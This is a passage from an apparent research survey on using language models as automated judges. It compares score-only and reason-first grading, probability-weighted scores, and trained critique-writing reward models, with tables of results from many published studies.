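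In 2023, several groups had language models write these lists. *Error Analysis Prompting*, released that March, was an early attempt. *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of it in which the model found the errors but also supplied the score, so the score did not have to match the list. The paper's own method, AutoMQM, asks the model only for the errors, and a program adds up the score. It needed worked examples in the prompt, because without them the models tended to write lists that were uninformative or hard for a program to read.

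In *INSTRUCTSCORE* (May 2023), Xu, Wang and colleagues trained a small model to compare a text with a correct version and report the type, place and severity of each error, with an explanation. Each minor error lowers the score by 1 point and each major error by 5. To create the training data, they gave GPT-4 correct sentences and told it to insert a set number of errors and explain them.

Xu and colleagues catalogued ten ways the reports went wrong. In one report, the model marked a major error at the phrase "whole family loves reading", which appeared in the correct version but nowhere in the translation. Other reports listed the same error twice or described something correct as an error. Any of these faults can change the score, even if the arithmetic is correct. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 check several reports on each text, then trained the model further on the reports with the fewest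 faults.

*TIGERScore*, released in October, extended error lists beyond translation to tasks such as summarization, mathematics and following instructions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the model on about 42,000 examples, and it does not need a correct version for comparison. For each error it gives the location, an explanation, a suggested correction and a penalty between 0.5 and 5, and the score is the sum of the penalties. The model chooses each penalty itself, which makes the scheme more flexible than MQM but less transparent, because a reader can't see why an error received a penalty of 3.5 instead of 2. Human reviewers judged 70.8% of the explanations accurate.

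Kocmi and Federmann (2023) published *GEMBA-MQM*, which needed no training, the same month. They gave GPT-4 the MQM categories and the same three worked examples for every language pair. They also added a "critical" severity worth 25 points.

An earlier version of Kocmi and Federmann's prompt included a category for local conventions such as currency and date formats. The model marked "euros" as a currency error in a correct English translation of a Czech sentence that gave a monument's admission price as 16.50 euros. Across 15 languages, GPT-3.5 put 32% of the errors it marked into this category. When they removed the category, about half of those errors moved to other categories and the rest disappeared. The errors that moved suggest that the model sometimes marks a passage first and then chooses a label for it. This also supports asking for written reasons, because a score alone would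 have been too low without showing that currencies were the cause.

Later work has mostly tried to improve the lists. *MQM-APE* (2024) extended GEMBA-MQM with automatic correction of the translation to get better error annotations. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) changed the prompt so that each marked error comes with an explanation, for example that the German translation leaves out "the account holder". *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) ran GEMBA-MQM and G-Eval on reasoning models, with mixed effects on agreement. These models write a reasoning trace before the error list or score, and almost all of them wrote more when they judged a text to be poor. The GEMBA-MQM score still follows from the list, but the list now depends on a much longer text before it.

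### The number written and the average

When a judge writes its own score, developers can read it in two ways. They can take the number that the model writes, which is usually the most likely one. Or they can use the probabilities that the model assigned to all the possible numbers and calculate the mean:

$$\bar{s}=\frac{\sum_{s} s\,P(s \mid x)}{\sum_{s} P(s \mid x)}$$

G-Eval uses the mean because Liu and colleagues noticed two problems with the written score. One digit often dominates, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and models usually write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. As a result, many texts tie. In an example from *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a judge puts 60% of its probability on 30 and 40% on 40, so the mean is 34. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the G-Eval formula with a denominator,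 which corrects for any probability on tokens that are not valid scores. If a tenth of the probability in this example went to words instead of numbers, the uncorrected sum would be 30.6.

Some companies do not reveal their models' probabilities. Developers can instead ask for the score many times and average the replies, but this takes longer. When Wu and colleagues ran G-Eval on a standard set of 1,600 summaries, scoring one criterion took about 2 hours with one reply per summary and about 45 hours with 20.

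The following figures are invented. Two answers receive these probabilities on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Answer | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Most likely | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 4 | 3.90 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.15 |

The judge would write 4 for both A and B, so they tie. The mean puts B ahead by 0.25 because the judge leans toward 3 for A and toward 5 for B.

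Such small differences often contain real information. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the mean score with the most likely score on pairs of answers where people had a clear preference. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, prompts and types of question. Ties accounted for most of the gap. When OpenAI's GPT-4o scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9 without giving reasons, the most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs on one benchmark. The mean chose the answer people preferred in 72% of those ties, compared with 50% for guessing.

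Kim and colleagues also tested two smaller models. For both, the written number did better than the mean when the prompt followed guidelines for human raters, but slightly worse when it followed G-Eval's instructions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of items two raters put in the same order. Liu and colleagues warn that ties can inflate this statistic, so part of the written number's advantage with the first prompt may come from ties.

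A rationale can remove the difference between the two readings. Suppose the judge writes that each answer is "good overall, with one weakness, which merits a 4". The next number is then almost certain to be 4. If 4 has a probability of 0.98, and 3 and 5 have 0.01 each, then A and B both have a mean of 4.00, and the judge's preference for B is gone. Wang and colleagues found that, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for single answers on that benchmark averaged 0.103 without reasons and 0.039 with them. They attribute the narrower spread to the model committing to one line of reasoning.

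In the formula for reason-first judging, the uncertainty is in the choice of rationale rather than in the score. If the judge would write a rationale leading to a 3 for answer A in 35% of attempts, and one leading to a 4 or 5 in the proportions shown in the table, then averaging the scores over many rationales gives the same 3.90. But with only one randomly drawn rationale per answer, B scores higher 42% of the time, the two tie 34% of the time, and A scores higher 24% of the time. Even with 20 rationales per answer, B has the higher average only about 83% of the time. A single reading of a score-only judge's probabilities shows the same preference for B.

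How much harm this does depends on why the judge was uncertain. In the cable problem, a judge could settle any doubt about the solution by working out the price of the bundle, and a judge that did so had good reason to become more certain. No such calculation is available for two short stories of nearly equal quality. If the judge writes a rationale that ends in a "4" for both, it becomes more certain without having any new evidence.

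## Whether prompted judges agree more with people when they reason first

Writing a rationale first can move a judge's score closer to people's ratings or further from them. Researchers test this by having the same model grade the same texts twice, once giving only a score and once writing its reasons first, and comparing both sets of scores with human ratings. For prompted judges, free-form reasons usually make little difference to agreement and sometimes reduce it. Writing reasons first helps most when the prompt does not say what a good answer looks like, and it works better when the prompt controls what the judge writes.

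### Early gains and a broader test

In an early study from 2023, Chiang and Lee found that ChatGPT's ratings correlated better with human ratings when the model was asked to explain them. The correlations were the highest then reported on two standard test sets, though the restrictive wording of the score-only prompt may account for part of the gain.

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test of 11 models on 20 datasets. These contained over 70,000 human-rated items, including translations, recipes, dialogue, toxic messages and steps in mathematical reasoning. The standard prompt repeated the instructions given to the human raters and added "Do not explain your answer." Asking the models for reasoning instead did not systematically improve their agreement with the human raters.

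The result covers 20 datasets, so it is unlikely to reflect one unusual task. But losses on some datasets could have cancelled out gains on others, since the judges' performance varied widely. GPT-4o's rank correlation with people was 0.82 for reasoning steps in school mathematics and 0.17 for one set of Chinese–English translations. On graded ratings, all the models agreed better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues tentatively suggest that non-experts and models both rely on surface features. If so, a gain in agreement with non-experts may not carry over to experts.

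### When the prompt already contains the standard

Reasons may add little because the prompt has already done their work. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with a benchmark of nine kinds of task, including tool use and following instructions. Each item came with a model answer and hand-written criteria describing what each score from 1 to 5 required. They removed these aids in turn and measured how well GPT-4o's scores, averaged over five attempts, correlated with human scores:

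| Aids in the prompt | Score only | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and model answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Model answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Writing reasons first made almost no difference when GPT-4o had the criteria, and it helped most when GPT-4o had neither aid. A judge without criteria has to decide what counts as a good answer, and writing may help it do so. Still, GPT-4o did much better with criteria and no reasons (0.641) than with reasons and neither aid (0.487). The comparison covers only one model, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for others.

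*Lessons Learned in Assessing Student Reflections with LLMs* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) also found little benefit from reasoning first when the judge had a clear rubric. The study used 17,509 short comments by students on what had confused or interested them in class, which trained raters had scored from 1 (vague) to 4 (specific). "Writing the problem statement" earned a 4 because it names a definite part of the course, while a longer comment about being too tired to pay attention on a Friday earned a 1.

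Elaraby and Litman told a small Mistral model to "Think critically, consider all aspects, and then decide", and tried this with no example ratings and with seven different selections of examples. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement. In four of the eight settings, agreement was lower than when they asked for the score alone. It was higher in three and the same in one. The highest kappa was 0.624 without reasons and 0.607 with them.

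Well-chosen examples helped more than reasoning did. With no examples and no reasons, the Mistral model's agreement with human raters was 0.595. Adding three rated comments similar to the one it was grading raised this to 0.624. A much smaller model that Elaraby and Litman trained on 6,680 rated comments reached 0.658, close to the 0.668 agreement between human raters. The prompted judge probably lacked information about how raters applied the scale, which it could not get by reasoning longer about a six-word comment.

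### How the score is read

The effect of reasons also depends on whether the developer uses the most likely score or the mean of the judge's score probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested both with four models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. In the condition with reasons, the prompt asked for a brief explanation before the score. The table shows accuracy in percent when the models scored answers one at a time, with a tie counting as half right:

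| Judge | Most likely score, no reasons | Most likely score, reasons first | Mean, no reasons | Mean, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 85.1 | 88.0 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 69.6 | 79.3 | 72.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7 | 60.4 | 72.1 | 63.8 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0 | 64.3 | 75.2 | 64.6 |

Reasoning first slightly improved GPT-4o's agreement with people when Wang and colleagues used its most likely score, but slightly reduced it when they used the mean. The three small models did worse with reasons either way, but their agreement fell far more with the mean. The rationale had narrowed the spread of probabilities, so taking the mean recovered less information. In the scoring tests that used the mean, judges did better without reasons in 30 of 40 comparisons. These came from only four models and two benchmarks, so they are not 40 independent results.

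The test may be somewhat unfair to reasoning, because Wang and colleagues took the mean after a single rationale, and another attempt might have produced different reasons and a different score. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on whether a summary was factually consistent with its article. Taking the majority verdict raised accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3. Always choosing the most likely token gave stable verdicts but slightly lower accuracy than an average single run.

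Haldar and Hockenmaier's results suggest that a developer who uses only one rationale per answer will underestimate how well a reason-first judge can perform, though their study did not compare judges with and without reasons. Averaging the scores from several rationales takes more compute, and the fair comparison is with a score-only judge whose probabilities the developer also averages. Yamauchi and colleagues averaged five scores both with and without reasons, and still found no benefit from reasons when GPT-4o had full criteria.

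### Whether the kind of task matters

Wang and colleagues did not find that reasons helped most in mathematics and programming, even though a judge can check each step there. When they used the mean, reasons lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy on mathematics and code from 81.9% to 70.2%, its largest loss in any category. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 87.0% on the same questions but rose from 94.3% to 97.1% on ordinary chat. A brief explanation may leave out the calculation that would reveal a mistake. A small model may also make a mistake of its own and then rely on it.

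The form of the verdict mattered more. When the judge chose the better of two answers instead of scoring them, writing reasons first helped all three small models. Prometheus 2 got 75.4% of MT-Bench pairs right with reasons and 33.4% without, which is worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers is harder for a judge, so the benefit of reasoning can outweigh the information lost from the probabilities. With reasons, GPT-4o gained slightly on MT-Bench but lost about two points on RewardBench.

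Larionov and colleagues compared models trained to reason at length with similar models that were not. When judging summaries, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with people much more than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, on factual consistency (0.565 against 0.331), but less on coherence, relevance and fluency. This fits the idea that reasoning helps with claims a judge can check one by one but not with qualities a reader takes in all at once.

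OpenAI's models showed nearly the opposite pattern. The reasoning model o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o-mini on factual consistency (0.242 against 0.430) and better on coherence (0.482 against 0.321). Each pair of models also differs in training, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of reasoning.

The o3-mini model offers a cleaner test because users can set how much it reasons. Going from low to high effort raised its correlation with human ratings of English–German translations from 0.471 to 0.577, but its average correlation on summaries barely changed, from 0.335 to 0.337. The extra reasoning may have helped more with translation because the judge had to look for specific errors and classify them, whereas for summaries it gave a score for each quality. However, the gain was much smaller for Hebrew–English translations, from 0.413 to 0.421.

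Judges have the least to check when they rate stories. In *COKE*, Joshi, Venkatapathy and colleagues studied ratings of human-written stories on aspects such as the ending, the humor or the characters. Readers often disagreed, and their agreement was poor even on how heartwarming a story was, the aspect they agreed on most. When the prompt contained no examples, writing reasons raised the correlation between the ratings of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and those of individual readers from 0.024 to 0.105. With five examples and no reasons, the correlation was higher, at 0.144.

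Joshi and colleagues then trained small models in which one part wrote an explanation and another used it to score the story. A scorer that saw only the story and the aspect reached a correlation of 0.272. Adding generated explanations lowered this to 0.204, even with scores averaged over ten explanations. In another experiment, they trained the writing part to produce explanations more like those of human readers, but this did not clearly improve the predicted ratings. Their correlation with readers' ratings fell from 0.090 to 0.078, although the average squared error improved.

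Joshi and colleagues suggest a cause in the way a model learns to write. In their data, the word "I" is common in praise ("I loved the ending"), while criticism more often uses "It". If every vampire story in the training data received praise, the model may begin its explanation of a dull one with "I", continue with "loved" because that word often follows, and then give a high score to match. Joshi and colleagues therefore had the model write keywords about the story before its explanation. The scorer then read the story and the keywords but not the explanation. With a larger writing model and 100 sets of keywords per story, the correlation reached 0.314, slightly above the 0.304 of a single human reader. These were small trained models, so the result is only indirect evidence about large prompted ones.

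### Consistency and the strength of the judge

The strongest case for reasons among recent tests concerns judges' consistency rather than their agreement with people. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, introduced SAGE, a test that needs no human ratings. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 models compare all 15 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. One measure is the share of pairs in which swapping the order changes the verdict, so 3 of 15 gives a score of 0.2. The other counts how many verdicts would have to change to produce a coherent ranking. For example, a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would need one verdict changed.

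In the main experiment, the judges explained each verdict before giving it. When Feng and colleagues asked for the verdict alone, most judges became less consistent. This happened both when the answers came from models of very different ability and when one model had written all six answers, which made them harder to tell apart. On the harder set, a mid-sized Qwen model's inconsistency rose by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved.

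These results measure consistency, not agreement with people. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect score on both measures, whether or not the longer answers were better. Feng and colleagues show that models with less consistent verdicts also tend to make more errors on benchmarks with known answers (rank correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9). But this compares different models, so it does not establish that a particular model becomes more accurate when giving reasons makes it more consistent.

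Feng and colleagues suggest that weaker judges need reasons more than strong ones do. But in their own results, the supposedly weaker Qwen model was more consistent than DeepSeek-V3 when both gave reasons, contradicting itself on 41% of the hard pairs compared with 47%. Wang and colleagues' small models did better with reasons when choosing between two answers but worse when scoring them.

A test on newer models fits the idea somewhat better. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, found that built-in reasoning helped small judges but not the most capable ones. However, its reference scores came from other models, and all its judges already had to write a long structured rationale.

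Another experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests a different explanation. When the judge wrote its grading criteria once for each question and then applied them to every pair of answers, the share of pairs whose verdict depended on the order of the answers fell by 16.1%. A judge that writes new reasons for each pair can favor brevity in one comparison and detail in the next, and fixed criteria make this less likely.

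### Free and structured reasoning in mathematics

Mathematics grading provides the most direct comparison between free and structured reasoning. *Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) tested judges on two collections of competition solutions with human grades, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. Letting judges reason freely before scoring did not significantly change their agreement with the human grades, and it often made their scores less consistent. Judges given a structure for their reasoning often agreed with the human grades more than judges that did not reason before scoring. Structure helped most with models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

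Suppose a student's proof is correct except that it leaves out one case. A judge reasoning freely might call this a small gap and give 6 out of 7. On another attempt, it might dwell on the missing case and give 2. The judge finds the same fault both times but deducts different amounts for it. A structured prompt could have the judge list the steps a full proof needs, mark which are present, and deduct a set number of points for each missing step. The two attempts would then be much more likely to produce the same mark.

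The most reliable method in the study was a simple prompt that asked the judge to compare the student's solution directly with a reference answer. It ranked among the top three for all five models and first for three of them. More elaborate procedures did worse, including G-Eval, debates between judges, and a method in which the judge writes questions to check its own work.

No method was best for every problem. *Mixture of Graders* tested 13 methods on the same two collections, the first of which has 1,000 annotated solutions to 500 problems. For 76% of problems, the best method was not the one that did best overall. Some of this is luck, because with 13 methods, one will often land closest to the human grade by chance. But a small model trained to pick a method based on the problem and the reference answer reduced the squared error by up to 27.8%, so part of the variation must be predictable.

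The newest tests mostly leave reasoning switched on, so they show how well reasoning judges perform but not how much the reasoning contributes. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) tested 14 models on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers had inserted errors into correct proofs, and two experts graded the results from 0 to 7. The quadratic weighted kappa between the experts was 0.76. None of the models reached 0.70, even with a reference solution, a marking scheme and a majority vote over 16 attempts. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the highest kappa for any model was 0.53.

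Structure also helped when Ospanov and colleagues had models write a defence of each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair each defence was, with more attempts for the most promising grades. Compared with the majority vote under an established grading prompt, agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The test used only 48 solutions to six problems, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

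Other evidence suggests that judges mainly struggle to decide how many marks to deduct for a fault. *RefGrader* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably recognised incorrect proofs but struggled to give the right partial credit. For the 2026 olympiad, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used a jury of three leading models, and its organisers then checked every solution by hand. Small problems in the wording of the marking scheme were a major source of disagreement between the jury and the human graders, and better reasoning cannot fully make up for such problems.

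### A parallel with people

People can also judge worse after analysing their reasons. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams. Experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about an unrelated topic. The average correlation between students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.11 for those who had analysed the jams and 0.55 for those who had not.

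Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons drew the students' attention to features that did not matter much, and that the students then adjusted their preferences to match. Joshi and colleagues give a similar account of the vampire story, in which the first words of an explanation push the score in a direction the story does not justify. In a second experiment, on choosing college courses, Wilson and Schooler found that students who rated every feature of every course gave the courses more similar ratings. This is a different effect from the narrowing Wang and colleagues observed, in which the models became more certain of the score for a single answer.

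Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested how far such parallels extend in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. They chose six tasks that people do worse when they deliberate. Reasoning also made models much worse at three of them: recognising strings that follow a hidden grammar, matching faces, and learning categories that have exceptions. On the grammar task, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview was 36.3 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly. On the other three tasks, reasoning did models no harm or helped. One of these was choosing an apartment from long lists of features, which people lose track of when they deliberate but a model can keep in its context.

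The parallel therefore holds only where people and models share the difficulty. That may be true of rating stories, since much of what makes an ending work is hard to put into words, but it isn't true of grading proofs, which mathematicians do by working through the steps. A judge that reasons badly about those steps needs better reasoning rather than less. None of the six tasks involved judging the quality of a text, so the results apply to automated judges only by analogy, even for stories.

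## Whether trained judges that write critiques beat those that output only a number

Developers can train a judge, rather than just prompt it, to write critiques that lead to correct verdicts. In most matched tests, judges trained this way have equalled or slightly beaten judges that output only a number. The gains tend to be larger on reasoning problems and on questions unlike those in the training data. In the most accurate designs, the judge writes a critique and a value head then produces a score.

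A matched test trains both kinds of judge from the same base model on the same preferences. Without that control, other differences can easily outweigh the effect of writing critiques. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar reward model from a base with 4 billion parameters (learned weights). It scored 75.7% on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, while a 2024 scalar model with 70 billion parameters had scored 72.2%. Neither model writes anything, so the smaller model's lead must come from a better base model, better data or better training.

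### Con-J, a judge that learns from its own good and bad judgments

Ye and colleagues ran a matched test with Con-J, the judge that returns a rationale followed by a 1 or a 2. They started both kinds of judge from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. The training data held about 120,000 human preferences on writing tasks such as poems and headlines, 50,000 on mathematics and 50,000 on code. The annotators recorded only which answer was better, so the model had to supply its own reasons. The training has three steps:

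1. Sampling: the untrained model judges each pair of answers eight times, with some randomness. If all eight judgments favor the same answer, there is nothing to contrast. The developers therefore also tell the model which answer is better and ask for a judgment to match, once with the right hint and once with the wrong one.
2. Sorting: a judgment counts as good if its verdict matches the human label. It counts as bad if it picks the other answer or makes no clear choice.
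3. Training on contrasting pairs: each pair has one good and one bad judgment of the same two answers, and training makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one.

The third step uses a method called direct preference optimization. Let $p$ be the prompt with the two answers, $j^+$ the good judgment and $j^-$ the bad one. The probabilities under the model in training are $\pi$, those under a frozen copy of the original are $\pi_0$, and $\eta$ is a constant. The penalty for a pair is

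$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\eta\log\frac{\pi(j^+\mid p)}{\pi_0(j^+\mid p)}-\eta\log\frac{\pi(j^-\mid p)}{\pi_0(j^-\mid p)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same curve that the Bradley–Terry formula uses to turn a difference in scores into a probability. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the penalty is 0.69. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the good judgment and halves that of the bad one, the penalty falls to 0.63.

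The model needed the bad judgments as well as the good ones. When Ye and colleagues trained it only to imitate good judgments, its accuracy on writing was 54.6%, barely above the untrained model's 53.6%. Their explanation is that "answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" can be a good judgment of one pair, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped can be a good judgment of another. A model that only imitates can learn to write such sentences without learning when each version applies.

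The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human labels, in percent:

| Judge | Writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Con-J before training | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Scalar model | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

Con-J beat the scalar model in all three subjects, but only its 3-point lead in writing was statistically significant. Most of Con-J's improvement over the untrained model came from training on human preferences, which the scalar model also received.

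Ye and colleagues then trained a version of Con-J that gives its verdict without a rationale. It did about as well as the full version on ordinary mathematics questions. They suggest that the answers already include the working, so the judge may gain little by reasoning through them again. The test covered only mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the rationales produced Con-J's lead on writing tasks.

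Rationales did help when the training data was misleading. Ye and colleagues took mathematics questions with one correct and one incorrect solution and planted a false clue in some of the pairs. In one experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions in a conversational style and the incorrect ones in a formal style. In another, it lengthened the correct solutions by restating them at the end. A judge could learn to choose by style or length without checking the mathematics. The test set reversed the clue, so a judge that relied on it would choose the wrong answer.

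Con-J held up better than the scalar model after this biased training. It also did significantly better than the version without rationales once more than 20% of the training pairs had the style clue, or more than 33% had the padding. A plausible reason is that Con-J also had to learn to write the rationales, which depend less on the planted clue than the verdict does. This is the best evidence from Con-J that writing reasons improves a judge, and tests on ordinary questions alone would not have shown it.

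### Better verdicts with less fitting reasons

Con-J's training rewards a judgment for its verdict, regardless of the rationale. Ye and colleagues checked how this affected the rationales by comparing five versions of Con-J trained on between 2,000 and 50,000 contrasting pairs. GPT-4o graded each rationale for correctness and for how well it fitted the verdict. As the judge became more accurate, its rationales became more correct but fitted its verdicts less well. These grades are only a rough guide, because they come from a model and exclude questions where that model disagreed with the human label.

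In one example, soldiers must build a 2,000-metre line in five days and average 350 metres a day for the first three. The first answer miscalculates the remaining distance as 1,400 metres and gives 700 metres a day for the last two days. The second correctly gets 950 metres and 475 a day. Con-J chose the second, but its rationale described the first as "straightforward and accurate" and compared only how the two answers were presented, so it doesn't explain why the first answer lost.

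Another example shows how a rationale can expose a fault in the data. A question asks for the date 30 days before 12 August 2021. Con-J preferred the answer "July 13" and praised its date arithmetic. The dataset's label favors "July 12", so this counts as an error, but 13 July is correct. Someone reviewing Con-J's apparent mistakes could catch the bad label by checking the stated reason, whereas a scalar model's score would not have shown them what to check.

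### Critiques with a value head

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) kept the value head but had the model write a critique before scoring. The value head computes the score from the question, the answer and the critique. They first trained the model to imitate critiques by Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model. They then had it write its own critiques of the training answers and trained the value head on those.

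The resulting judges were more accurate on RewardBench than scalar models built from the same bases, by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion. Ankner and colleagues also used the judges to choose the best of 16 answers from a chat model. The chosen answers beat a rival model's answers slightly more often than those the scalar models chose, by 1.84 points at the smaller size and 0.89 at the larger.

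Training the value head on the judge's own critiques was crucial. When Ankner and colleagues trained it on a larger model's critiques instead, the small judge's accuracy fell by 5.60 points, to below the scalar model's. The value head had learned from better critiques than it would receive in use.

Some of the critique-writing judge's gain may come from the extra training it received from a larger model. Both judges learned from preference labels supplied by Llama 3.1 405B, but only the critique-writing judge also learned from the first set of critiques, which the same model wrote. Developers have since tried to do without the larger teacher. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* has the model write and filter its own critiques, and *EnGRICH* uses critiques from people.

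### The probability of "Yes"

The generative verifiers of Zhang and colleagues, which average the probability of "Yes" over 32 rationales, have no value head. The paper's headline result is a rise from 73% to 93.4% on grade-school problems, but the 73% is for a single unchecked answer. The comparison with a number-only verifier is more modest. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds only on grade-school mathematics and had each choose the best of 32 solutions to harder problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

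| Subject | One unchecked answer | Number-only verifier | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The advantage of reasoning grew from 0.5 points to 3.5 as the problems moved further from the training data. This advantage seems to come from the rationales and not from replacing the value head with a word, because a verifier that answered "Yes" or "No" immediately did about as well as the number-only one, or slightly better. Averaging over several rationales explains only part of the advantage, since a single rationale beat the number-only verifier on college mathematics. Averaging also takes a lot of computation, since checking 32 solutions with 32 rationales each requires 1,024 rationales per problem.

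### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

In 2025, several groups trained judges with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Each attempt is a rationale with a verdict, and it earns a reward if the verdict matches the label. The judge can therefore learn from its own attempts which kinds of reasoning lead to correct verdicts.

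Liu, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-GRM in this way (*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, 2025). Given a question and some answers, the judge writes principles suited to the question, critiques each answer against them, and scores each from 1 to 10. Without the principles, its average accuracy across four benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 67.5%.

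They also trained a scalar model and a critique-out-loud model from the same base, Gemma 2 27B, with all the training data each could use. In the table, PPE stands for Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark with one part based on people's preferences and another on whether answers are correct:

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE preferences | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
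| Scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Critique, then value head | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one critique | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The critique-out-loud model's advantage from 2024 had almost disappeared. DeepSeek-GRM had the highest average, but its lead came entirely from RewardBench and RMB. The scalar model did best on both parts of PPE, even against 32 filtered critiques. On these figures, a developer who cared most about predicting people's preferences would have chosen the scalar model.

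DeepSeek-GRM improves with repeated attempts because each one can use different principles, and adding up the scores gives a finer scale than 1 to 10. A scalar model returns the same number every time, so repeating it doesn't help. But DeepSeek-GRM's best result also depended on a scalar model, which Liu and colleagues trained to predict whether a critique had led to the correct verdict. They kept the half of the critiques that it scored highest. A reader can see those critiques but not why they scored higher than the rest.

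Liu and colleagues also gave the model the correct verdict as a hint when preparing some of its early training examples, much as Con-J's developers did. They noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in those critiques, especially on reasoning tasks, perhaps because a judge that already knows the verdict has less need to find the fault.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained their judge, J1, without human preferences. For 17,000 of the 22,000 training pairs, they had a model answer a garbled version of a user's request and treated that answer as the worse one. The other 5,000 pairs set correct solutions to mathematics problems against incorrect ones. J1 judged each pair in both orders and earned a reward only if it was right both times, which discouraged it from favoring whichever answer came first. During training it learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer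 and recheck the candidates.

J1's training raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on PPE from 65.8% to 69.6%. An earlier judge trained on the same pairs with direct preference optimization reached 67.9%, so reinforcement learning probably accounts for some of the gain. J1's main results do not include a scalar model trained on the same pairs. The 8-billion-parameter version of J1 scored 59.8%, slightly below the 60.9% of ArmoRM, a scalar model of the same size trained on about 45 times as many pairs.

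RM-R1, another judge trained by reinforcement learning, scored 70.2% on RM-Bench with 7 billion parameters and 76.1% with 14 billion. Lee and colleagues later got 77.8% from a newer Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters by prompting it to write rubrics and evaluations, without training it as a judge.

### Reasoning written for a scalar model

Lee and colleagues (July 2026) published the most recent matched comparison. They trained a scalar model, a generative judge and two combined designs from the same Qwen model on about 43,000 questions with ranked answers. In both combined designs, the model writes a rubric, an evaluation of each answer and a score from 0 to 10. A second copy of the model, fitted with a value head, reads all this text and computes the final scores.

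One combined design rewards the writer when its own written scores are in the right order. The other, LatentRM, ignores the written scores and rewards the writer for helping the value head. If $y$ is the correct ranking, training tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim P(r\mid x)}\big[\log P(y\mid x,r)\big]$$

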